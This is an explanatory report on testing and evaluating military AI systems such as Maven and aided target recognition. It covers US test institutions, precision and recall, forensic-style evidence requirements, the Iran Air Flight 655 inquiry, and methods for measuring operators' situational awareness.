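# Assessing military AI for situational awareness and control under combat conditions

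## Military AI systems and how armed forces test them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets in imagery, assemble a picture of the battlefield, propose plans, and steer vehicles and weapons. Most newer systems use machine learning. To build a model that recognises tanks, developers show it many examples and correct its mistakes until it learns its own procedure, rather than writing one out. The trained model can work well and still be hard to inspect. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of internal parameters, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and those parameters generally have no straightforward meaning.

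A government that wants to buy such a system needs evidence about how often it is right, in what conditions, and what happens when it is wrong. Military AI adds two questions to the usual ones about range, weight and reliability: whether users understand the situation better with the system than without it, and whether they can direct, correct and stop it in the time they have. Both are harder to answer for combat, because smoke, jamming, deception and exhaustion are difficult to reproduce on a test range.

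### Four kinds of system

Target-recognition software searches pictures or other sensor data for objects of military interest and labels them. The US Army is adapting one such tool, aided target recognition (AiTR), for use on drones. "Aided" means that the software flags possible targets for a soldier to judge. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*, the Army trains the models on imagery from a range of environments so that they can pick out hidden or camouflaged targets in poor conditions. Developers at the C5ISR Center, an Army research centre for sensors, communications and computing, have tried the tool with an operational unit and refined it in response to soldiers' comments. They plan a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona.

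A decision-support system gives commanders analyses, recommendations or plans but leaves the decision to them. The most prominent current example is the Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 project to apply machine learning to drone footage and now draws on more than 150 data sources, including satellite imagery, radar and signals intelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. On the operator's screen, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component proposes a weapons platform and munition for each target. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

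Officials describe Maven's success mainly in terms of volume. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports two such claims from a September conference. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 after the United States went to war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Tom's Hardware reported only about 20,000 active users in the spring, so the two counts probably use different definitions of a user. The officials' figures come from people with a stake in the programme and measure use and speed, not how many of the objects Maven marked were labelled correctly.

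Predicting the future is harder for these systems than describing the present. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as the flight of a shell, from predictions about what people will do. Analysts have neither accurate models nor directly observed data for predicting an enemy commander's next move, and some uncertainty will remain however good the software becomes.

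Autonomous vehicles and weapons act on their own outputs. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on. Many autonomous vehicles are not weapons in that sense, such as the US Navy's MQ-25 Stingray, an uncrewed carrier-based aircraft used mainly to refuel other aircraft. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, has entries on the Stingray and on the Army's air-launched effects, which are small drones that an aircraft releases in flight. The US defence budget for 2026 has a dedicated line of $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, of which $9.4 billion is for uncrewed aircraft, according to Tom's Hardware.

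Language-model agents are the newest kind of military AI system. A large language model learns from huge quantities of text to produce text, and an agent is a program that uses such a model, along with other software, to work towards a goal in several steps. The US Army Research Laboratory has built an experimental planning platform of this type called COA-GPT (COA stands for "course of action"). Staff officers draw their intentions on a shared map, and the software generates and compares options. The laboratory took the platform to a large Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. It aims to shorten planning from days or hours to seconds, according to DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, but the platform is still a research testbed.

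Army Cyber Command already uses agents, in a broader sense, for routine tasks on networks. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) quotes its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, as saying that people still supervise all of this work. A governance board decides, agent by agent, which ones may go on to work unsupervised. Like a buyer of military AI, but on a smaller scale, the board must decide how good an agent's record under supervision has to be before that supervision can end.

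In practice the four kinds overlap. Maven contains target recognition and a recommender, and according to Newsmax it has also used Claude, US company Anthropic's language model. A fault in one part can cause errors in the next. If the recognition software labels a bus as a missile launcher, a recommender that works correctly will assign a suitable munition to the bus. Testers therefore have to examine each part and then the whole system with its users.

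### Who tests, and when

US law and policy distinguish three kinds of test. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office that serves Congress, describes who conducts each.

Developmental testing takes place while the system is still being developed. It is meant to find faults and check the design against the specification. The vendor and the government share this work. The programme office, which manages the purchase, may have its own test officials who run trials or review the vendor's data.

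In an operational test, government testers independent of the developer examine the whole system with ordinary users in realistic conditions. They judge whether the system is effective, meaning that a unit can accomplish its mission with it, and suitable, which includes factors such as reliability, availability, safety and training. The test normally takes place before the decision to go to full-rate production and uses items from an early, small production run.

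Live-fire testing, also a government task, checks whether a system configured for combat can withstand attack (survivability) and whether its weapons do the intended damage (lethality). Software is often attacked through a network. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E judged four of twelve systems not survivable and two only partly survivable, mainly because they were vulnerable to cyber-attack.

An operational test needs a tester with no stake in the result and a system close to the one that troops will receive. A trial with soldiers does not necessarily meet these requirements. When the C5ISR Center took AiTR to an Army unit, the developers were there to improve their own product, which is sensible but still counts as development.

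In the Pentagon, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose powers Congress wrote into law in 1983, oversees operational and live-fire testing. DOT&E approves the test plans of major programmes and reports to Congress and the secretary. The services carry out the trials. The Army does this through the Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC), which merged its range and its test centre at White Sands, New Mexico, in June 2026, according to DVIDS's *White Sands Missile Range ceremony marks command transition and reorganization* (2026). The Navy has the Operational Test and Evaluation Force, which DVIDS's *Operational Test and Evaluation Force hold Change of Office Ceremony* describes as the service's only independent command of its kind.

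Other countries divide responsibility for buying and testing weapons differently. In France, the Direction générale de l'armement, the state agency that buys weapons, also runs the technical centres that test them.

The American results give some idea of what a separate tester finds. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E had 173 systems of all types under oversight, most of them unrelated to AI. It could judge the operational effectiveness of 11 and found 4 fully effective. It could judge the suitability of 13, and 3 passed. The numbers are small and one year may be unrepresentative, but in the previous nine years only about half of systems passed on each measure. DOT&E rated the testing itself fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations. Its reasons for marking down the rest included test articles that differed from the fielded system and too little data for a rigorous analysis. The Pentagon began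 to cut the office's staff in May 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By August 2026 it had closed public access to the office's reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

AI has to pass through the same institutions, with some extra stages. The National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023) summarises four steps that Jane Pinelis, then responsible for AI assurance at the Pentagon's digital and AI office, described to a workshop in 2022. Testers first run the vendor's model in a laboratory on data they have held back. They then integrate it into the larger system, which may be an old one not designed to work with AI. Next they add the human operator,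 and finally they run the operational test. Pinelis considered this last step the easiest in one respect, because her office always has a partner to carry it out with, and the hardest in another, because AI-enabled systems, especially autonomous ones, are very difficult to test operationally.

One reason for the difficulty is that conventional testing relies on interpolation. If a gun shoots straight in frost and in summer heat, an engineer who knows some physics can be fairly confident that it will on a mild day. The Department of Defense's developmental test office explains in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that machine learning has no comparable underlying theory, and that small changes in the input can produce chaotic changes in the output. Two good results therefore guarantee little about the conditions between them. The model may also change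 after the test. The office has no approved policy on testing AI yet and refers testers to its guidebooks, while the Department of Defense (2026) offers a separate guidebook for autonomous systems. Operational testers already have a manual, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

### Accuracy, precision and recall

Laboratory tests on held-back data yield a handful of standard numbers, and it is easy to misread them. Suppose that software must decide, for every vehicle in view, whether the vehicle is a target. It can be right in two ways, by raising an alarm at a target or by staying silent at something else. It can also be wrong in two ways: a false alarm, or a missed target. Three measures summarise the counts:

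- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right.
- Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through an area and 20 of them are targets. The system detects 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Not a target | 49 | 931 | 980 |
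| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The system finds 19 of the 20 targets, so recall is 95%. Accuracy is also 95%, since 950 of the 1,000 answers (19 + 931) are right. But only 19 of the 68 alarms point at a target, so precision is 28%. A vendor could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, yet a crew that fired at every alarm would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

The cause is the base rate, the share of targets among everything the system looks at. Five per cent of a large number of harmless vehicles is more than 95% of a small number of targets. Written out, with *r* for recall, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *p* for the base rate:

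precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If the same software examines 1,000 vehicles of which 500 are targets, it raises 475 correct alarms and 25 false ones, a precision of 95%. If only 2 of the 1,000 are targets, precision falls below 4%. A developer may reasonably build a test set with equal numbers of tanks and lorries to get enough examples of both, but the precision measured on it will not hold on a road full of civilian traffic. To raise precision to 90% in the original example without detecting fewer targets, the developer would have to cut the false alarms from 49 to 2, a rate of about 0.2%.

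Accuracy is also misleading when targets are rare, because a program can score well without finding any. A program that never raised an alarm would be right about 980 of the 1,000 vehicles and score 98%, higher than the system that finds nearly all the targets. The Department of Defense guidebook gives a more extreme example, in which a predictor that always answers that terrorists are not about to attack would be 99.99999% accurate but useless.

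Some evaluators combine precision and recall into a single F1 score, their harmonic mean. Here it is 0.43. A system that found only 28% of targets but was right in 95% of its alarms would have the same score, yet commanders would not treat the two systems as interchangeable. A ship's crew under missile attack would accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, while in a town full of civilians false alarms may be far worse than misses. Developers can usually trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse, by changing the threshold at which the system raises an alarm. According to the guidebook, testers should check with the system's users that the chosen balance suits the mission.

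Even the full table does not show where the errors fall or what people do with the 68 alarms. The single missed target may have been the only one under trees, in which case recall in woodland was zero that day. People with an hour to spend might check each alarm and discard the 49 false ones, but with only two minutes they might approve all 68. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. The Pentagon's buyers appear to agree. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a request to industry for a test system that would compare human-AI teams with people alone and AI alone, simulate stress and failing networks, and attack the models as an enemy would.

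A buyer who has a figure of 95% therefore still has most of the work to do. The buyer must find out whether an outsider could trace the figure to preserved records, repeat the test and get the same answer, as a forensic-level assessment would require. The buyer also needs to know whether the system gives operators a more accurate understanding of their surroundings, whether they can stop it before a mistake becomes a strike, and how well it performs under jamming, in smoke and against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Other open questions are how many trials it takes to show that a failure is rare and whether results from the Arizona desert hold in a European forest. Language models are harder to test because they may answer the same question differently on two occasions. An official eventually has to decide how much of this evidence is enough to sign a contract.

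## What forensic-level evidence would require

Defence testing has no established "forensic-level" standard, so a supplier who uses the phrase promises nothing specific. Forensic science, the use of scientific methods to establish facts for a court, offers a reasonable meaning for it. Like buyers of military AI, courts regularly have to act on an expert's technical results that they cannot check themselves, and a mistake may deprive someone else of liberty or life.

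On that model, a forensic-level assessment lets an outsider trace every claim to preserved records and repeat the work, and every claim has a known error rate. Criminal rules of evidence do not require a defence ministry to meet this standard when it buys software, but a ministry might choose to because it expects a hostile examination later by a losing bidder, a parliament or an inquiry into a strike.

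### Validity and error rates in forensic science

*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), sets out what makes forensic evidence trustworthy. The report covers methods for linking a trace from a crime scene to a source, such as comparing fingerprints, bullets or bite marks. PCAST distinguishes foundational validity from validity as applied.

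Foundational validity means that the method can work. Studies must show that the same examiner gets the same result again (repeatability), that different examiners agree about the same samples (reproducibility), and that their answers are right at a measured rate that suits the intended use (accuracy). Validity as applied means that the examiner in a particular case used the method properly and claimed no more than the studies support. DNA analysis of a single person's sample has foundational validity, and the probability of a chance match is tiny, but a laboratory that mixes up two samples will still get the wrong answer.

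A laboratory trial of target-recognition software can provide evidence about its foundational validity, but it cannot establish validity as applied, which is whether the copy on a particular drone, with its own camera, settings and crew, worked as well as the software did in the trial.

Testers can validate a fully specified procedure by checking each step. Fingerprint comparison relies on an examiner's judgment, which PCAST treats as a black box, so researchers have to give many examiners many problems with known answers and count the mistakes. The FBI did this with 169 examiners and 744 pairs of prints. A neural network's learned procedure is also very hard to check step by step, so a black-box study is the better way to test it.

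PCAST considers measured error rates indispensable. Without them, a jury told that two fingerprints match can't judge how much weight to give the match. Practitioners had long described fingerprint analysis as infallible, but an FBI study found a false match rate of about 1 in 604, and possibly as high as 1 in 306 after allowing for sampling uncertainty. A study by another crime laboratory found a rate of 1 in 24, and possibly as high as 1 in 18.

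The error rate cannot be calculated from past cases, because nobody knows the right answer to most of them. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million because the agency knew of one mistake in 11 million identifications. That figure is correct only if the agency knew of every mistake. The same problem applies to software that has marked thousands of targets in a war. Unless somebody checks what was at each location, the number of known mistakes is only a minimum.

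US federal judges use a shorter list, which the Supreme Court gave them in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it
- whether it has a known or potential error rate
- whether standards control its use
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it.

The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011) describes the Daubert list of factors as non-exhaustive, with testing first. The list sets no maximum error rate, so judges have to decide what rate is tolerable for the purpose, as a buyer of AI would. General acceptance is probably the least useful factor for new military software, because few outside specialists have examined it. PCAST also warns that agreement among practitioners is no substitute for measured error rates.

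### Five requirements for an AI assessment

These ideas lead to five requirements for evidence about AI: preserved raw records with a chain of custody, exact identification of the model version and configuration, results that an outsider can repeat, known error rates, and independence from the seller.

A chain of custody is a documented history of who held a piece of evidence from its collection onward. It lets a reviewer judge whether anyone could have altered or replaced the evidence. For a computer file, the tester can also compute a hash, a short code derived from the file's entire contents. Any later change to the file will, for practical purposes, produce a different hash. A hash can't reveal tampering that happened before it was computed, so the recording equipment should compute it as soon as it saves the file.

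The records also have to contain enough to explain a mistake. An investigator needs at least six things from the log:

| Record | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|
| Sensor input | Whether the object was visible, and so whether the sensor or the model failed |
| Model output | What the system reported, and when it reported nothing |
| Confidence | Whether a different alarm threshold would have prevented the error |
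| Screen contents | Whether the operator had the right information in view |
| Operator action | Whether the operator checked, overrode or simply accepted the output |
| Synchronised time | Whether the operator decided before or after the output appeared |

Testers have to save data from periods when the system raises no alarm, or at least a random sample of them if storage is short. A log that covers only alarms contains no missed targets, so nobody can calculate recall from it.

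The tester must also record exactly which system produced the results, because otherwise nobody can show that they apply to the system being sold. A product name and version number are not enough. Two copies of one model with different alarm thresholds will find different shares of the targets, and a new camera or an update to the software that resizes the pictures can also change the results. The record should include hashes of the model and the surrounding software, every setting, the sensor's hardware and software versions, and the date of each change. If the model runs on the supplier's own servers, the buyer never receives a file to hash, so the supplier has to freeze the version and give an outside tester access to confirm it.

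An outsider can repeat part of the work by feeding the preserved sensor data through the preserved model and comparing the new outputs with the logged ones. The outputs should match, or nearly match, provided the log includes the starting value for any random numbers the software uses. A large difference means the record is incomplete or somebody has supplied the wrong version.

A replay cannot show how people would have reacted to a different output. If the software had flagged a lorry a second earlier, the drone might have turned and its camera recorded a different scene. To check claims about the whole system, an outsider has to run a fresh trial with new crews. That requires a record of the original terrain, weather, target positions, instructions and training. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a different result refutes the first one or reflects different conditions. PCAST asks for access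 to the data and software, and for several studies by separate groups.

Measuring an error rate requires a record of where every target and decoy was, made independently of the system under test, for example with satellite-positioning receivers on the vehicles. Under PCAST's criteria, the samples must be numerous and resemble real cases, the participants must not know the right answers, and the researchers must choose their method of analysis before they see any results.

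A poor test design can make the error rate look much lower than it is. In some studies of firearms examiners, the gun that had fired each bullet was always among the candidates, so examiners could work partly by elimination. In an addendum to its report, PCAST (2017) estimates that this design understated false matches more than 100-fold. A trial in which crews know that every scene contains a target has a similar flaw.

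Testers should also log each time the system gives no answer. PCAST gives the example of a method that, in 1,000 trials, returns 990 inconclusive results and 10 false matches. Its makers could claim an error rate of 1%, even though every definite answer was wrong. Even after 100 tests without an error, the true error rate could be as high as 3%.

A test result holds only for the kinds of case tested. PCAST accepted some computer programs for interpreting mixed DNA samples, but only for mixtures from three people in which the person who contributed least supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA. An assessor of military AI should be just as specific about a system's operating envelope, the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work.

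Finally, people with no stake in the outcome should run or oversee the test. A government programme office does have a stake if its budget depends on a good result. In drug trials, the manufacturer usually pays, while independent physicians collect the data. An AI supplier could similarly provide equipment and engineers, but it should not choose the test scenes, see them in advance or decide which runs to discard. The log should record who chose the scenes, who discarded runs and who had access to the test data. Without a record of access, it may be impossible to establish later whether the developers tuned the model on the test pictures.

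### The shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, the US cruiser *Vincennes* fired two missiles at an approaching Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The crew had mistaken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. All of the roughly 290 people on board the Airbus died. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar but relied on people to identify them. Although Aegis was not AI in the modern sense, the case is a good test of the requirements because the crew's memories differed from what the ship's computers recorded.

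Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Later that month, the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* described contrary reports from other ships. Defence officials replied that the radar on the *Vincennes* was much more accurate than the radar on the nearby frigates, which was a reason to examine what it had recorded.

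Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry behind the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). According to the report, a courier took the ship's magnetic tapes to a Navy laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia. Staff there signed for them on 6 July, copied them and extracted the data, losing less than 1% of one non-critical tape.

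The tapes held two separate measurements of altitude. The ship's radar had tracked a steady climb to 13,500 feet, where the first missile hit. The airliner's transponder, a device that answers radio queries with a code and an altitude, had reported a steady climb to 12,900 feet three seconds before the impact. Yet the tactical information coordinator, whose job was to pass on information about the aircraft, testified that he had reported a falling altitude at a range of 11 miles, possibly again at 10, and at 9. Three others on watch supported his account, although it was unclear whether they had reached that view independently.

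Fogarty's timeline underlines the events that come from the tapes, so a reader can separate them from what witnesses remembered. The main conclusions rest on the following evidence:

| Conclusion | Recordings | Testimony |
|---|---|---|
| The airliner climbed until the missile hit | Radar and transponder altitudes | Witnesses on the frigate *Sides* agreed |
| It transmitted only a civilian code | Transponder replies | Witnesses on the *Sides* agreed |
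| An operator saw a military code | No such code for this aircraft | The operator and others on watch |
| The coordinator reported a falling altitude | None cited | The coordinator and several listeners |
| The captain relied on spoken reports, not his own console | None for his console | The captain |

US intelligence associated the military code with Iranian F-14s. The console data helped explain how an operator could have seen it. He had selected the airliner at take-off and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the device he used to query transponders did not follow the plane automatically. The device may have kept querying the airfield and received a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The tapes make this explanation plausible but don't prove it, because they contain no record of the reply.

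Synchronised time also made it possible to explain why the ship's air control supervisor remembered the plane at 7,800 feet and a range of six miles. The tapes showed it at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell towards the sea.

The false altitude reports remain unexplained. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have called out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes, or that he had confused the two numbers on his display. Navy medical specialists thought that under stress he might have unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. A recording of the ship's internal voice circuits would have shown what he said, but the published report cites none. Fogarty's team had to estimate the times of some events and warned that those events might be out of order.

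Analysts could reconstruct what many operators had done at their consoles, but they could not extract data from the system that drove the displays of the captain and his two senior officers, so the recordings don't show what those three called up on their screens. The large displays in front of them could not show altitude in real time. The system's own data correctly showed the plane climbing, while the captain was hearing that it was descending.

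Better records might not have settled why the captain fired. Crowe thought it unlikely that the altitude reports were decisive, since the captain was fighting gunboats, had received no answer to his warnings and had very little time. But General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal.

The inquiry handled custody of the evidence well but was not very independent. Fogarty worked for the command whose forces had shot the plane down, and the head of Dahlgren's Aegis programme office led the technical analysts. Their finding that the plane climbed is still convincing, because the radar, the transponder and witnesses on another ship all support it. Their finding that Aegis functioned as designed is less reassuring, because the design left altitude off the main display, a choice both Fogarty and Crowe wanted the Navy to reconsider.

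### Audits, accident investigations and benchmarks

The *Vincennes* inquiry was an accident investigation, which starts from a single bad outcome and works backwards to its causes. This method can reveal faults that no tester thought of, but it cannot produce an error rate. To learn how often crews misreport altitude, the Navy would have had to examine many other tracks, including those on which nothing went wrong.

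An audit compares a system, or the organisation behind it, with a set of rules. An auditor might confirm that a developer documented its training data, restricted access to the model and followed its own test plan. A developer could do all of this and still sell an inaccurate product. Likewise, PCAST says that accreditation, training and standard procedures are valuable in crime laboratories but do not show that a method works.

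A benchmark measures a model's accuracy on a fixed set of problems with known answers, so anyone can run a model on it and compare scores. The score usually describes the model alone, without the sensor, the display or the crew, and developers may have trained on the problems if they are public.

A forensic-level assessment needs elements of a benchmark, an accident investigation and an audit. Testers check the complete system, in the version on sale, against known answers and count its errors. They keep records that would satisfy an accident investigator and let an auditor confirm that they followed the test plan. This costs far more than any one of the three methods, so a buyer would probably reserve it for systems whose mistakes can kill people.

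The standard also fits some products better than others. Target recognition resembles fingerprint comparison because each answer is right or wrong, and a tester can find out which. When software proposes a plan of attack, there may be no single correct plan to compare it with. Assessors can still preserve the records and measure narrower errors, such as a route over a destroyed bridge, but they cannot give a single error rate for the overall quality of the plans.

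### Forensic science's own failures

Forensic science has a poor record, so it may seem an odd standard for AI. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* recounts that in 2009 the National Academy of Sciences found little rigorous research to validate the basic premises of many forensic disciplines. PCAST lists some of the consequences. When the FBI re-examined hairs that its experts had matched under the microscope, DNA tests showed that 11% of the matches came from different people. The FBI and the Justice Department also did an initial review of trials in which FBI hair examiners had testified against the defendant, and found scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95% of cases.

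These failures support the standard, because the disciplines concerned had not met it. Examiners claimed certainty without measuring their errors, which researchers found once they ran the tests. DNA analysis started similarly, with early enthusiasts calling it infallible although laboratories had no validated procedure for declaring a match. In 1989 a New York court refused to admit DNA evidence. Scientists then developed reliable methods, and analysis of single-source samples became forensic science's best technique.

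Some forensic organisations told PCAST that experience, professional standards and research on how features vary could establish validity without a direct test. PCAST replied that none of them had identified an alternative that would work. The Justice Department had objected that the 2016 report overlooked numerous suitable studies, but had none to add when PCAST asked for them. A military supplier that offers years of service and satisfied users in place of error rates makes much the same argument as the forensic organisations, and its system still needs a direct test.

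The objection is stronger against the institutions that apply the standard. Judges have had the Daubert factors since 1993 and have still admitted weak evidence. The rule-makers who amended the federal rule on expert testimony in 2023 found that courts had consistently misapplied the factors, according to JD Supra's *New Amendment Reiterates and Reinforces the Existing Standard for Admissibility*. A defence ministry could likewise write all five requirements into a contract and then accept a system that fails them, so someone needs the authority to reject it.

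### The burden and secrecy of logs

Soldiers and engineers have practical reasons to dislike heavy logging. Uncompressed colour video at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and 30 frames a second fills about 670 gigabytes an hour, and a small drone has little weight or power to spare for storage. Sending the data home uses scarce bandwidth and may reveal the drone's position. Compression reduces the volume but alters the picture, so replaying the video through the model may not reproduce what it did.

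Most of this burden falls on systems in service. In a trial, the buyer can fit extra recorders, collect them afterwards and keep all the data. Army evaluators already pair soldiers' reports with system logs. In the field, a system could continuously save the small records (outputs, confidence, settings, operator actions and times) and hold raw sensor data in a buffer that it overwrites unless something happens. It should also save random samples, or the archive will contain only incidents. The *Vincennes* recorded its radar and much of its operators' activity during a battle with 1988 technology, though a cruiser has far more room than a drone. When an expendable drone does not return, its log is usually lost too, so claims about how such drones perform in combat will have to be more modest.

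An enemy can also use logs to learn what a sensor can see, which camouflage defeats the model and when operators tend to intervene. Encrypting the logs reduces the risk if a vehicle is captured. A supplier may also refuse to give its model to an outsider who could pass it to a competitor.

A team with security clearance and no connection to the programme can do the outside review, inspecting the logs and running the model on a government computer without taking a copy away. The government can later publish the findings with the sensitive parts removed. The U.S. Department of Defense deleted names, rules of engagement and intelligence from the *Vincennes* report but left in the altitudes, which were enough to correct the first public account. A classified assessment still does not meet PCAST's criterion that other scientists should be able to review the data, and mistakes are more likely to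 go unnoticed when fewer people can check the work.

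## Situational awareness and how to measure it

A log can record what appeared on an operator's screen at a given second, but not what the operator understood, which buyers often care about more. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) point out in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that many systems are required to maintain or improve situational awareness. Yet operational testers have no standard method for measuring it, and the measures they use are inconsistent and rarely objective.

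### Perception, comprehension and projection

Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer, developed what is probably the most widely used model of situational awareness. It has three levels: perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next.

Suppose an infantry company is holding the south bank of a river, and one of its soldiers is watching a drone's video feed.

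- Perception: the soldier notices four tracked vehicles 6 km north of the river, driving towards it at 20 km/h.
- Comprehension: two of the vehicles carry folding bridges, so the enemy probably means to cross. The platoon at that point has no anti-tank missiles.
- Projection: the vehicles will reach the river in 18 minutes. The company's missile team needs 15 minutes to get there, so the commander has three minutes to send it.

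A soldier who sees all four vehicles but mistakes them for supply carriers has good perception but poor comprehension. Experience helps at every level, because experts know where to look and what usually follows, but it can also mislead them. Green and colleagues give the example of air traffic controllers who see what they expect and overlook that an aircraft is a different type from the one on their flight strip.

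Situational awareness covers the information a person's own task requires, rather than everything on the battlefield. The same knowledge might therefore earn a good score for a drone operator but a poor one for a company commander.

### Machine, operator and team

The machine picture is what the system's own data and outputs say about the situation. The people relying on it may believe something else, as the captain of the *Vincennes* did about the airliner's altitude. Testers therefore have to score the two separately and then compare them, which gives four combinations:

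| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | Both recognise the bridge-layers | The software labels the bridge-layers, but the soldier overlooks the label |
| **Machine wrong** | The software labels them as lorries, but the soldier recognises them in the video | The software labels them as lorries, and the soldier agrees |

An operator's overall score can hide which of these is happening. Suppose two crews each judge 100 vehicles, and the software is right about 90 of them:

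| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 87 | 80 |
| Only the machine right | 3 | 10 |
| Only the crew right | 1 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 9 | 2 |

Both crews judge 88 vehicles correctly, but Crew A catches only one of the software's ten mistakes, while Crew B catches eight. Crew A's results are alarming if the buyer is relying on people to correct the software. Crew B, however, rejects or misreads many correct outputs. The next section covers why people accept a machine's mistakes.

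Team awareness is harder to define. Members of a staff have different jobs, so they don't all need the same facts, but each must know what their own job requires and agree with colleagues about any facts they both need. If the drone operator and the commander both need to know where the bridge-layers are, testers can ask them at the same moment. The testers should count how often both are right as well as how often they agree, because two people can easily make the same mistake.

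### Scoring the machine picture

Testers can score the machine picture without questioning anybody, provided they have an independent record of where every vehicle was. They save the display's contents at a chosen moment and pair each track, meaning each object the system is following, with a real vehicle nearby. They must decide before the trial how far apart a track and a vehicle may be and still count as a pair. A generous limit makes any system look better. They can then measure:

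- Missed tracks: the share of real vehicles that have no track.
- False tracks: the share of tracks that match no vehicle, including second tracks on a vehicle that already has one.
- Position error: the distance between a track and its vehicle. Testers should report the largest errors as well as the average.
- Identification error: the share of tracks with the wrong label, broken down by type. Confusing two models of tank matters less than labelling an ambulance as a tank.
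- Age of the data: the time since a sensor last observed the vehicle.
- Calibration: whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

These figures depend on one another, so a supplier should not be able to choose just one to report. If software deletes every track that is more than a minute old, its data will look fresher but it will miss more vehicles. Its measured position error may also fall, because testers can measure that error only for vehicles the system is still tracking.

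The age of a track matters most when the target is moving. A bridge-layer travelling at 20 km/h covers a kilometre in three minutes. A track that was accurate to within 10 metres three minutes ago may now be a kilometre out, and the operator won't know unless the display shows when the sensor last detected the vehicle.

To check calibration, testers group the identifications by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. An invented set of 600 shows the method:

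| Average stated confidence | Identifications | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| 75% | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| 55% | 100 | 56 | 56% |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and results, weighted by the size of each group:

error = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |share right − stated confidence|

Here *n* is the number of identifications in a group and *N* is the total. The result is 7 percentage points, almost all from the top group, where error matters most because operators are least likely to check an answer given with 95% confidence. A well-calibrated system can still be useless. If half of all vehicles were tanks, software that answered "tank, 50%" every time would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the crew distinguish tanks from other vehicles.

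These methods work for a vehicle's present position and identity. Testers can also score a predicted position by waiting to see where the vehicle goes. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) points out that waiting doesn't always settle a prediction of an enemy commander's intent, because people may still dispute it after the event.

### Stopping the exercise to ask questions

Endsley also devised the best-known way of measuring what operators know, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Testers stop the exercise without warning, blank the screens and ask questions. The procedure has five steps:

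1. Testers interview experienced operators and list the goals of the job, the decisions it involves and the information each decision needs. Researchers call this a goal-directed task analysis.
2. They turn the list into questions at all three levels, such as "Where are the bridge-layers?", "What are they for?" and "When will they reach the river?"
3. They choose the moments for the freezes in advance and keep them secret from the operators.
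4. At each freeze, they hide the displays and the operators answer from memory. The exercise then resumes.
5. They score the answers against the true situation at that moment. A simulator can supply the positions, but an expert with full knowledge of the scenario usually has to judge the answers about meaning and what comes next.

Green and colleagues warn that the task analysis takes considerable time, but without it testers may ask about things that don't matter to the job.

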